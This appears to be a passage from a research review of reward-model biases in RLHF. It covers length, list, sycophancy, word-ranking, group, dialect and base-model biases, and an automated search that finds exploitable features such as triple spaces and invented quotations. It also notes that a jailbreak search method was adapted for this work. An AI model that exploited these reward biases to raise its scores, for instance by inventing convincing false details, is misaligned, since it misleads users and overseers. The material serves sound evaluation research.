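Win rates alone can't show whether people share a reward model's preference, but Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of the human majority. Their four reward models preferred the list-like version in 89.5% of pairs and disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of pairs (the miscalibration rate). Even if the models chose the list in every pair where they disagreed, the majority must have preferred it in at least about 74.5% of pairs.

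On vagueness and jargon, where the miscalibration rate was over 50%, the reward models predicted people's preferences no better than chance. In one sample pair for vagueness, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer says that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. It is broader, but the reader learns very little from it.

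Sycophancy shows why both measures are needed. The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, so skew alone would not reveal a problem. But their miscalibration rate was substantial, which means that the models and people often chose flattery in different pairs.

Even a perfect reward model would have a miscalibration rate above zero, because the majority of three annotators sometimes picks the answer that people generally don't prefer. Suppose annotators agree with one another 73% of the time, as the InstructGPT labelers did, and all pairs are equally difficult. Each annotator then picks the generally preferred answer about 84% of the time, and the majority of three picks it about 93% of the time. A perfect model's miscalibration rate would therefore be about 7%. Compared with that, 15% for structure is quite low, but the average of 39.4% over all five features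 is much too high for noise in the labels to explain.

With 100 pairs per feature, the margins of error reach 10 points. Averaging over four reward models reduces them only a little because all four scored the same pairs. The 60.1% skew towards longer answers is therefore weak evidence by itself. Comparisons between features also need some care because vagueness and sycophancy had their own sets of prompts.

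Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same pairs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. They chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. Checking a reward model against these judges would therefore not reveal the same preference, just as checking it against GPT-4 Turbo would not reveal an emoji bias.

### Broad prompts and how-to prompts

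Wang and colleagues found in their format tests that Skywork-V2-8B gave higher scores to answers with lists on how-to prompts, but not on the broad mixture of prompts. For both sets, they told the rewriters to keep the length, tone, facts and all other formatting the same. A broad average can hide a strong preference. For example, if 5% of the broad prompts ask for instructions, and a list raises the score by 2 points on those but lowers it by 0.1 points on all the others, the average effect of a list is 0.05 × 2 − 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.005 points. The tester would report no preference, although lists strongly raise the score whenever a user asks how to do something.

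A language model wrote the how-to prompts, while the broad prompts came from existing datasets, so the preference for lists may come from this difference rather than from the requests for instructions. Running the test on generated prompts about another subject, such as dream interpretation, would show which is the cause.

The result also does not show that the preference is a fault, because the format check measures only the reward model's preference and not the LLM judge's. A preference for lists would be more worrying when a user asks for comfort after a break-up, and a tester could detect it only by scoring such prompts separately.

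### Padding a correct solution

To test reward models on padded maths solutions, Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words.

They did not measure the gap between the short and padded versions directly. They counted how often each one beat the incorrect solution:

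length effect = P(padded correct beats incorrect) − P(short correct beats incorrect)

This standard is lenient because a reward model fails only if length changes how often it picks the right answer. It can give a padded solution a lower score, as many readers would, and still pass if that solution outscores the wrong one as often as the unpadded version does.

All five reward models in the test failed, but not all in the same direction. The oldest, an OpenAssistant model based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct and incorrect maths solutions were of similar length. It chose correctly much more often when the correct solution was padded, because it favoured longer text. Several of the newer models picked the correct solution less often once it was padded, which Fein and colleagues attribute to overcorrection in the curated training data.

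Reber and colleagues' work exposes a weakness in this design. Only the padded version has been through a rewriter, so the measured effect includes anything else the rewriter changed. Fein and colleagues checked that the short solution was correct before an 8-billion-parameter model padded it. If that model introduced an error, a reward model would be right to give the padded version a lower score. But the rewriter alone can't explain why the reward models' scores moved in opposite directions, because all the models scored the same texts. The older model's result also counts against the idea that length bias is mostly an artefact of comparing ordinary answers. That idea may hold for only some reward models.

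Skywork-V2-8B, one of the newer models and the one Wang and colleagues tested, penalises length on the padded solutions, although its scores on RewardBench 2 have a positive rank correlation with length of 0.27. A tester who had only the correlation would conclude that the model favours long answers. Both results can hold because longer answers in the benchmark may be better, and because the correlation pools answers to different prompts, whose scores have no common level. The edited pairs are more useful to a developer deciding whether to correct the model, since adding a penalty on length would make this fault worse. Fein and colleagues instead reduced the effect by removing a length-related direction from the model's activations.

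### Edits that overturn a preference

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) starts from a pair of different answers, rather than two versions of one answer as in the tests so far, and examines which edits reverse the reward model's preference. The edits target 15 attributes, including verbosity, assertiveness, correctness and harmlessness. For each attribute, GPT-4o identifies the relevant words in both answers, then makes edits based on them to worsen the preferred answer or improve the rejected one. The preference flip rate is the share of comparisons in which the edited answer changes the winner.

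They applied this method to three small reward models from OpenAssistant, including the DeBERTa model that favoured padded solutions. The DeBERTa model was the only one of the three trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data. As one would expect if the method works, making the preferred answer more harmful was among the edits most likely to flip this model's choice on comparisons from that dataset, and its ranking of the attributes had little in common with those of the other two models.

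A flip rate is a poor measure of bias strength because it also depends on how far apart the original answers' scores were. An edit that lowers the winner's score by half a point will flip a preference if the winner led by 0.2 points, but not if it led by 5. Flips are also often desirable when the edit changes an answer's correctness or harmlessness. The method can show whether a choice depends on a listed feature, but it can't find biases that aren't on the list. Automated search is meant to find those.

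In one example, a user asks about betting on dog fights, and the DeBERTa model rightly prefers the answer that declines to help. Adding disrespectful language or false information to that answer raised its score. Adding details to the rejected answer on how to spot a winning dog also raised its score, and one such version scored higher than the refusal. Jiang and colleagues found that two larger, 8-billion-parameter reward models also sometimes preferred the disrespectful version.

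## Scoring every word: preferences about subjects, values and groups

Christian, Kirk and colleagues had reward models score every possible one-token answer to a single question, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is the unit of text that a language model reads, usually a word or part of a word. A model's vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, few enough to score them all, and the scores are comparable because every token answers the same prompt. The top and bottom of the ranking can reveal preferences that a tester would not have thought to check with an edited pair.

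### The highest and lowest words

They tested ten open-weight reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters from the leaderboard of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Four are built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. The table gives examples from five of the ten.

| Reward model | Among the highest tokens | Among the lowest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | LOVE, felicity, sonder, wonder | Hitler, murderers, massacres, ransomware |
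| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | freedom, LOVE, LIFE, CONNECTION | .assertFalse, homosexuals, jihadists, .startswith |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | LOVE, subjective, LIFE, EXISTS | murdering, Hitler, genocide, Theft |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | LIFE, LOVE, disputed, opinion | Venezuela, Crimea, opioids, cigarettes |
| ArmoRM | LOVE, Happiness, LIFE, POSSIBILITY | Democrats, Republicans, terrorism, racism |

Some of these are sensible answers, and "subjective" and "disputed" are reasonable ways to avoid the question. But a high rank doesn't always reflect a value, since some high-scoring entries aren't answers. GRM-Llama3-8B, for example, gives its second-highest score to an end-of-text marker.

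The first two models in the table give their lowest scores to very different tokens, mostly words for violence, slurs and profanity for the Gemma model and mostly fragments of code for the Llama model. Christian, Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that the Gemma model was trained for harmlessness and the Llama model for helpfulness. But one developer trained both models on the same preference data, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. The difference therefore more likely comes from the language models that the two reward models were built from.

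### Disagreement, asymmetry, framing and frequency

To compare the models with people, Christian, Kirk and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two topics from Wikipedia and choose which one they rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million choices from 12,515 visitors, covering more than 7,000 topics. They had the reward models score each of these topics as an answer to a similar question, then compared the models' rankings with the visitors' using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

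The average τ between two reward models was 0.55, so they order about 78% of pairs the same way if there are no ties. Between a reward model and the visitors, the average was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. A developer who replaces one high-ranking reward model with another may therefore change which values the scores favour.

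The scores also distinguish better among good answers than among bad ones. In eight of the ten models, the score rose more steeply with a word's sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. Agreement with the EloEverything visitors was low for their top 100 topics (τ = 0.19) and lower for their bottom 100 (τ = 0.08). Most models ranked "The Holocaust", which the visitors put last, considerably higher. Christian, Kirk and colleagues suggest that this happens because labelers choose the better answer and never the worse one. They did not test this by training a reward model on labels that identify the worse answer.

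They then replaced "greatest" with "worst". Some answers scored similarly on both questions, although a model that treated the questions as opposites would reverse the scores. Fragments of code scored badly on both, while "depends", "impossible" and "sonder" (a coined word for realising that strangers have lives as vivid as one's own) scored well on both. On average, the models' scores also became more sensitive to differences among negative words than among positive ones. The paper compares this shift to framing effects in human choices, but only five of the ten models showed it individually.

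Reward models may also overvalue common words. When the question asked for the "best" thing, the score rose with a word's frequency in English in all ten models. The same was true of eight models for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Common words tend to be more positive, so the researchers repeated the analysis controlling for sentiment. The effect remained statistically significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They conclude that the control did not remove the effect. That is fair for "worst", but most of the evidence for "best" disappeared. A preference for common words could push a policy towards generic answers.

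### Words for groups of people

Some of the lowest scores go to words for minority groups. GRM-Llama3.2-3B gave "homosexuals" −11.31, compared with 3.25 for "LOVE" and −11.43 for the code fragment ".assertFalse". GRM-Gemma2-2B gave "blacks" −9.25, close to its scores for "Hitler".

These scores alone are weak evidence of prejudice, because the name of any group is an odd answer to the question. A tester would also need the scores for "heterosexuals" and "whites" for comparison. The plural noun "blacks" is also common in hostile writing, so a reward model may give it a low score more because of how the word is used than because of the people it refers to.

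The comparison with EloEverything avoids the second problem because its topic is "Black people". Visitors to the site ranked it about 200th, while its average rank across the reward models was 6,591st. The visitors are not a representative sample and had no incentive to answer sincerely, but the gap is far larger than for most other topics the paper discusses. "Universe", for example, ranked first among the visitors and 320th among the models.

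Christian, Kirk and colleagues think the likely cause is that words for these groups appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers in the training data. Their search for the lowest-scoring short token sequences offers some support, because it turned up "Jews" for both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. A reward model that had only learned to associate Jews with bad things should give the word a high score as an answer to "worst". Low scores on both questions suggest that the model penalises any mention of the group. A policy trained on such scores might learn to avoid the subject even when a user asks about Jewish history.

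### Values inherited from the base model

Christian, Kirk and colleagues found some evidence that a reward model's rankings depend on its base model, the language model it is built from. Whether two reward models shared a base model explained 27% of the variation in how similar their rankings were. However, leaderboard position explained much more, and the two factors overlap because the three highest-placed models in the sample are all built on Gemma 2 27B.

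Christian and colleagues tested the idea more directly with word lists from psychology. One dictionary, the Big Two, covers agency (pursuing one's own goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability") and communion (relationships with others, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship"). Many of its entries are stems, such as "achiev*", which the researchers completed by hand because an automatic search would count "winter" as a form of "win". A second dictionary covers five moral themes: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

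They scored the words as answers to 54 versions of the question, 27 about the best thing and 27 about the worst. For each reward model and version, they ranked the words by score and took the median rank of each category. This reduces thousands of word scores to a few numbers per model, such as the median rank of agency words.

On the positive questions, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, or about 0.4 standard deviations). On the negative questions the pattern reversed, as it should if the rankings reflect values and not just a preference for certain words.

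Both model families favor communion words over agency words, Gemma more strongly than Llama. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Llama models had an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma models had five communion words and no agency words. The paper describes this difference as a preference for agency in Llama models, but that is true only in comparison with Gemma.

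The results for the moral themes are less convincing. On positive questions, the Llama models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative questions. The Llama models ranked authority words higher than the Gemma models did both as the best thing in the world and as the worst, so that difference probably doesn't reflect how much they value authority.

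### Tracing the difference to probabilities

If the difference comes from the base models, it should be present before any reward training. Christian and colleagues ranked 82 Big Two nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies by the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to each as an answer. The same split appeared in the chat and pretrained-only versions of both models.

They also used a result from the theory behind DPO to turn the difference between two language models into a reward. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy for a reward r is

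π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking of answers. If Gemma is the base and Llama is the policy, the formula gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, and researchers can use that reward to rank every token.

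The raw formula can give large scores to tokens that neither model would ever produce. Suppose Gemma gives a nonsense token a probability of 10⁻¹² and Llama gives it 10⁻⁹. The log ratio is 6.9. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.01 and Llama gives it 0.4, the log ratio is only 3.7, even though users would notice this difference. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. "Freedom" then gets 0.76 and the nonsense token gets almost zero.

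To check this measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience" and "hierarchy". The measure identified these words when they compared the copy with the original.

Under the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" ranked first out of 85,517 shared tokens. "Love" ranked second to last, above only the double asterisk that starts bold text. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models, and the gap generally grew with model size. Every comparison used the same "greatest thing" question, so the results show that the difference holds across models but not whether it holds for other questions.

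### Training with the same data

The reward models on the leaderboard differ in base model, training data and training method. To remove the differences in data and method, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. They trained on either about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork or between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. They scored the vocabulary after every 1,000 training steps.

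In the Skywork runs, the gap between the Gemma and Llama reward models narrowed over the first 4,000 steps as the Gemma model raised words such as "choice" and the Llama model raised words such as "families". The gap then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578. The final gap was smaller with more data, and about 100,000 pairs were enough to remove most of the difference.

The paper calls the inherited bias "surprisingly durable", and two other results support this better than the Llama and Gemma runs do. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and they still differed from the Llama models at the largest amount of data. The GRM models from the leaderboard also differed by base model after more than 630,000 pairs. But the GRM method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may preserve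 its preferences too.

The new reward models may also have kept more of their base models' preferences because the researchers used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all the weights on the same pairs would show whether this matters. Even so, the data and settings were held fixed, so the differences must come from the base models. A developer who finds a topic bias therefore can't assume that cleaning the preference data will remove it.

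### Stating a group in front of an answer

The word rankings test how reward models score a group's name as an answer. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether a full answer scores differently when its writer states a gender or race. They put a sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." at the start of the answer and left the rest unchanged.

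In one test, the two answers differ only in the added sentence, and the researchers count how often the model chooses each one. In the other, they add the sentences to two different answers, one of which people preferred, and measure how much the model's accuracy changes.

A model built on Llama 2 7B, which Kumar and colleagues had trained on answers from Reddit's legal advice forum using upvotes as the preferences, failed both tests. It scored answers with "I am a woman." added above those with "I am a man." in 90% of pairs, and above those with no added sentence in 98.8%. It scored answers with "I am black." above those with "I am white." in 79% of pairs. Its normal accuracy was 79%, but fell to 61% when the worse answer began with "I am a woman." and the better answer had no added sentence.

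The 98.8% figure may have little to do with gender. The model also strongly preferred "I am a man." and "I am white." to no added sentence, so it may favour any personal statement, perhaps because Reddit users upvote answers from people who describe their own situation. A neutral control such as "I am tall." would help test this. Comparing "woman" with "man" isolates gender better, because the two sentences differ in only one word.

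The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Reward models trained on four Reddit forums consistently preferred "woman" to "man", and usually preferred "black" to "Hispanic" and "Hispanic" to "white". Reward models trained on Anthropic's data, where language models wrote the answers, preferred having no added sentence to having one that mentioned either gender, and tended to rank "white" above "black".

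Kumar and colleagues also asked the base models, before any reward training, which answer was better. Each model had different preferences. Flan-T5-Large, for example, preferred "white" to "Hispanic", while Falcon-7B preferred the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, the models' preferences became similar, which suggests that these preferences came mainly from the data.

This result can be true even though it seems to conflict with the finding that reward models inherit values from their base models. Reddit answers often include statements about the writer, so the data may give a consistent signal about such statements. Preference pairs probably contain much less information about whether freedom is better than love, so the base model's preference on that question is more likely to remain after training.

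### Dialect and politics

A reward model can also treat groups differently because of how they write. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) compared texts in African American Language with matching texts in White Mainstream English, using human-written and machine-translated examples. Reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on the African American Language texts, and often scored those texts lower than their matches. They also favoured replies in White Mainstream English when the prompt was in African American Language, so a policy trained on their scores could learn not to reply in the user's dialect.

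Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and got less consistent results. One test used reasoning problems written in both dialects, with the same correct answer after each version. Eight of the ten models scored the two versions significantly differently, but which version scored higher varied. Averaged over the models, the standard version scored 0.43 higher on algorithm problems and 0.14 lower on planning problems.

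Elle concludes that reward models have an incoherent dialect bias. But its test changes the dialect of the problem and keeps the answer the same, so it compares scores across two prompts, and scores for different prompts have no common baseline. That alone could produce an inconsistent pattern. Keeping the problem fixed and writing the answer in both dialects would avoid this.

In a second test, Elle used the "greatest thing" question to score tokens that occur in only one of the dialects. Tokens found only in the non-standard dialects, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored an average of 0.55 higher than tokens found only in standard English, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Here the prompt is fixed, but the words differ in meaning as well as dialect, and some, such as "Calculate", are poor answers to the question in any dialect.

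The word rankings are also a limited test of political slant. ArmoRM ranked both "Democrats" and "Republicans" near the bottom, and QRM-Llama3.1-8B did the same with the Korean word for politics. These models seem to penalise political words in general, a topic bias that doesn't favour either side. Fulay and colleagues observed political bias in reward models in 2024, although Christian and colleagues note that that study left the source of the bias open. To measure a slant towards one side, a tester would need left-leaning and right-leaning answers to the same question, matched for accuracy and writing quality.

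### From one word to whole answers

The main objection to word rankings is that policies rarely write one-word answers. Reward models learn mostly from full replies, so their scores for single tokens may reflect little more than loose associations. For instance, GRM-Gemma2-2B ranks "miraculous" above "miracle", although only the noun answers the question.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues tried to address this objection by searching for longer answers with extreme scores. They could not score every sequence of several tokens, so they adapted greedy coordinate gradient, a method other researchers had developed to break chatbots' safety training. The search starts with a filler string such as "x x x" and repeatedly swaps tokens to push the score up or down, using the reward model's gradients to propose replacements.

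On GRM-Gemma2-2B, the highest-scoring short answers the search found for the "greatest thing" question were "LIFE" and "LOVE" with the asterisks that mark bold text, both scoring over 9. These answers combine a topic the model scores highly with a format marker. Longer high-scoring answers often mentioned love or called the question subjective, as the best single tokens did. One answer to the question about the worst thing ever contained the sentence "This famous response WINS!"

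Christian and colleagues cite these results as preliminary evidence that the findings extend to longer text. But the sequences are not much closer to what a policy writes, because most are ungrammatical and a KL penalty would discourage a policy from producing them. The search also covered only one reward model, so it does not test whether Llama and Gemma models differ on longer answers. The 54 versions of the question don't address the objection either, because they all require a one-word answer.

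The dialect studies give the objection some support. In Elle's one-word test, dialect words scored higher than standard ones, while Mire and colleagues found that whole texts in African American Language often scored lower than their standard equivalents. The studies used different models and materials, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but a tester who relied on single words could get the direction of the bias wrong.

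Christian and colleagues also claim that the inherited values lead to meaningful differences in the behaviour of trained policies, but they did not train a policy, and their evidence is the reward models' ten highest-scoring tokens. A first step would be to have the Llama and Gemma reward models score pairs of full answers to ordinary questions. If a user asks whether to take a better job in another city, for example, one answer could emphasise independence and the other closeness to family, with the same length and quality of advice. If the Llama models favoured the first kind of answer more often than the Gemma models did, the difference would extend beyond single words.

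## Automated search for biases nobody has named

A tester can make edited pairs only for features someone has thought of. Scoring the whole vocabulary avoids that limit, but only for one-word answers. To look for unknown biases in full answers, Wang and colleagues had language models propose features, tested each proposal with edited pairs, and had a language model write variations on the best ones.

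They searched Skywork-V2-8B, which does very well on standard benchmarks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), its developers' paper, reports that the model and a close variant outperformed every other model compared. Fein and colleagues still listed Skywork-V2-8B first on RewardBench 2 in March 2026.

### How the search works

Wang and colleagues wrote down 20 prompt topics, such as Python debugging, medical advice and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory. For each topic, one language model invented scenarios and another wrote prompts for them. Every topic gets its own search, because a bias may appear only for some kinds of prompt. The search has five steps:

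1. Six open-weight language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model looks at several answers to one prompt, sorted by score, and lists features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. The instructions don't mention reward models, since that might prompt it to list well-known biases. They also reverse the scores, so the task reads as a search for what the worst answers have in common. This steers the proposals towards undesirable features.
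3. After merging similar proposals, the search has 64 candidates. GPT-5 mini adds each one to existing answers on a small batch of prompts. The reward model scores the pairs, which gives the bias strength, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges them, which gives a win rate for the version with the feature.
4. The search drops up to 40% of the candidates for low bias strength, then up to 30% of the rest for a high judge win rate. It keeps the 16 that come closest to the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures.
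5. A language model writes four variations on each survivor. The survivors and their variations go back to step 3, with new prompts.

Over five rounds of measurement, the search tests up to 64 + 4 × (16 × 4) = 320 candidates per topic and keeps ten.

Some of those ten will have looked good by luck, so Wang and colleagues tested them again on held-out prompts, with rewriters from three companies. To pass, a candidate needed a positive bias strength and a judge win rate below 50%, both statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Without a correction, if ten candidates had no real effect and each had a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 40% of the time. They then removed near-duplicates by hand, along with features they did not consider undesirable, which left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics.

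### Seventeen candidates, ten confirmed

The final test used prompts held out from the search. There was one p-value per rewriter for the reward model and one per rewriter for the judge. For each, Wang and colleagues took the second smallest of the three p-values, doubled it, multiplied it by 17 for the number of candidates, and required the result to be below 0.01. At least two rewriters have to show the effect, so one rewriter with odd habits can't produce a pass. Ten candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge. The three figures in the table come from the rewrites by GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in that order.

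| Prompts about | Feature added to the answer | Bias strength | Judge win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | 1.29 / 1.24 / 1.10 | 18 / 14 / 8 |
| The model's consciousness | Short explanations in brackets | 2.16 / 1.47 / 1.54 | 36 / 39 / 26 |
| The model's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | 0.84 / 0.95 / 0.57 | 12 / 11 / 12 |
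| Political opinions | Opening claim to be objective and unbiased | 1.16 / 1.33 / 1.32 | 36 / 41 / 40 |
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | 1.27 / 1.20 / 1.00 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism | 0.24 / 1.05 / 0.39 | 22 / 36 / 9 |
| Conspiracy theories | Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | 2.80 / 3.20 / 2.46 | 21 / 26 / 17 |
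| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | 1.73 / 2.08 / −0.17 | 32 / 55 / 11 |
| Unethical behaviour | Checklist for reporting the behaviour | 2.07 / 1.77 / 0.58 | 12 / 33 / 16 |
| Unethical behaviour | Mistakes that get people caught | 1.87 / 1.57 / 0.12 | 23 / 57 / 21 |

Two of the ten biases, encouragement to gather evidence and the mistakes that get people caught, are weaker than the rest. The test treats the reward model and the judge separately, so a candidate can pass even if the evidence for each comes from a different rewriter. For both of these biases, only GPT-5 mini's rewrites raised the reward model's score while the judge disfavored them. With encouragement to gather evidence, Claude Haiku's rewrites raised the score but the judge favored them too, while the judge disfavored Grok's rewrites but they did not raise the score.

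GPT-5 mini's rewrites gave the largest bias strength for 12 of the 17 candidates, compared with about six expected by chance. The search used only GPT-5 mini as a rewriter, so it probably favoured features that happen to score well in GPT-5 mini's wording. The most extreme case is long bullet points in TikTok ideas, with a strength of 6.37 for GPT-5 mini's rewrites and 0.27 and 0.99 for the other two rewriters'. Those two low strengths caused the candidate to fail the final test.

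The original answers raise a more serious doubt. Wang and colleagues print three random pairs each for five of the confirmed biases. For three of these (the quotation, the mental health advice and the mistakes that get people caught), eight of the nine originals are short refusals or statements that the model can't verify something. One original says only that it can't fulfil the request, and the rewrite adds a sentence about nervous behaviour and mismatched identification. Skywork-V2-8B may reward that sentence in particular, or it may give low scores to bare refusals and reward almost anything added to them. The rewriters had instructions to keep the length roughly the same, but an extra sentence more than doubles the length of a five-word refusal. Adding a harmless sentence of equal length to the same refusals would help distinguish between these explanations.

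What counts as a bias also depends on the judge. Ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" raised the score by about 0.9 points with every rewriter, but the judge's win rate was exactly 50%, so the phrase isn't a bias by Wang and colleagues' definition. It would be a bias under the stricter norm that Zhang and colleagues use for formats, and a policy could add the phrase to every answer with no downside. Conversely, some people might welcome the mental health advice that the judge marked down. Wang and colleagues argue that the biases they found are clearly undesirable to people, but they did not collect human ratings to check this.

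### Triple spaces

The preference for triple spaces has none of these problems. The edit leaves every word in place, results from the three rewriters agree closely, and the judge chose the triple-spaced version only 2% of the time. Of the ten biases, it is also the one people are least likely to think of in advance.

The search reached this bias by accident, after one sampled answer about politics contained a typo and the language model proposed typos as a feature. The table shows what happened to that proposal in later rounds, with measurements from each round's own batch of prompts.

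| Round | Feature | Bias strength | Judge win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6 |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0 |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3 |

Skywork-V2-8B gave lower scores to answers with the first two features, so a search that kept only features with positive strength would have dropped this line at the start. They stayed in the search because the filter removes at most 40% of candidates for low strength, and because the judge almost never chose answers with errors, which made these candidates hard to beat on both measures.

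Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics, with 240 pairs for each. The spaces raised the average score by 2.37 points for conspiracy theories, 2.31 for questions about the model's consciousness and 1.09 for medical advice. They lowered it by 2.20 for Python questions, 2.34 for short scientific explanations and 3.68 for workplace emails. The effect was clearly positive on 11 topics, clearly negative on seven, and too close to zero to determine its direction on the other two, how-to guides and emotional support.

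The average over the 20 topics is 0.07, so a test on an even mixture of these prompts would have found almost no bias. A broad mixture also hid this model's preference for lists, but here it would hide large preferences in both directions.

Nobody has explained the pattern. Wang and colleagues observe that the bias appears more often than not on conversational prompts that ask for plain text. That fits the penalties for code and web pages, where spacing can matter, but it doesn't account for scientific explanations and emails, which are also plain text. Wang and colleagues suggest looking for the cause in the model's internals.

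### Invented details

Another search used questions about plausible events that never happened, such as whether a software update had secretly enabled a feature in a video game. It found that Skywork-V2-8B rewards short quotations attributed to a named official or agency. In one pair, the original response says it can't verify the claim about the update. The rewrite adds that the game's maker has denied it and supports this with a made-up quotation.

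A developer who took the description literally might train the reward model to distrust quotations. Wang and colleagues suspected that the quotation was one case of a wider preference. Before seeing the final test results, they wrote a broader description by hand, which covered specific invented details and subtly false information about the event, without anything overtly wrong. They told the rewriters to keep the length roughly the same and not to turn a refusal into an answer or an answer into a refusal.

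The broader feature raised the score by 2.52 points on average (± 0.51), about twice as much as the quotations did. The judge chose the invented version in only 15.6% of pairs. The search had found a real bias, but its description of the bias was too narrow, and someone had to read the pairs to notice. The search could also have found a feature that often occurs alongside the real one, so Wang and colleagues recommend inspecting the pairs by hand.

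The result may also help explain why Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback can make language models more convincing without making them more accurate. Wang and colleagues speculate that reward models encourage this. Their test is consistent with that idea, but they did not train a policy.

### What the search can miss

Finding ten biases gives little indication of how many remain. To estimate what the search misses, Wang and colleagues injected known biases. They chose three features that a script can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and lists. They used the same reward model both as the model being tested and as the judge. For answers with the feature, they added b points to the tested model's score and subtracted b from the judge's score, then added random noise to both. Finally, they checked whether the language model in step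 2 proposed the feature.

The model often proposed the injected bias, even when the noise was much larger than the bias. But if it proposes section headings when the scores contain almost no sign of them, it may be guessing from general knowledge of what chatbots do. All three features are well known, so the result may not carry over to an unusual feature such as triple spaces.

The model's success depended heavily on how often the feature occurred in the sampled answers. It proposed the feature most reliably when many answers had it and many did not. If no answer has a feature, or every answer has it, nothing in the samples points to it. Each success rate is a rough estimate from ten trials. Eight successes out of ten, for example, would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 49% to 94%.

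The variation step can partly make up for this, because it produces features that no sample contains. Triple spaces occurred in 0.0% of the original answers, as did "Hope this helps!" and the checklist for reporting bad behaviour. To test whether variation helps in general, Wang and colleagues compared three searches that each tried 320 candidates:

- five rounds of measurement, with four variations per survivor
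- three rounds, with eight variations per survivor
- one round, with all 320 candidates proposed at the start

They scored each search with a sum that discounts near-duplicates. With the biases sorted from strongest to weakest,

total = Σ Rᵢ × (1 − highest similarity to any stronger bias on the list)

where Rᵢ is the strength of bias i, and similarity compares the embeddings of two descriptions. Suppose a search finds biases with strengths of 2.0 and 1.9. If their descriptions have a similarity of 0.95, the total is 2.0 + 1.9 × 0.05 = 2.1. If the similarity is 0.3, the total is 3.3.

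The five-round search did best and the one-round search worst, and the order was roughly the same across topics. But Wang and colleagues ran each version only once because of cost, and only six topics produced any biases that passed validation. They say firm conclusions need more runs. Even if the order holds up, repeated testing may explain it rather than variation. The longer searches test the surviving candidates on new prompts every round, which removes candidates that scored well by luck. The one-round search picks its ten finalists from 320 after a single batch of 32 prompts, so more of them will fail validation.

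Wang and colleagues list several other limitations. Language models wrote the prompts, which may not resemble what users ask. The rewriters may change more than the intended feature. The judge was expensive, so they searched only one reward model. A policy might never produce some of these features, since few language models put triple spaces between words. They conclude that the search probably didn't miss any obvious and widespread bias, although it found nothing for 13 of the 20 topics.

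That conclusion can apply only to features that raise the reward model's score but that the judge doesn't prefer. On how-to guides, one of the 13 topics, lists raise Skywork-V2-8B's scores by 2.30 points, but the search would discard that preference if the judge preferred lists too. The search is also poorly suited to finding features that lower the score, because it adds features and keeps those that raise it. It would probably miss a penalty for mentioning a minority group, like the ones that the word rankings suggest.

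### Training a model to explain score differences

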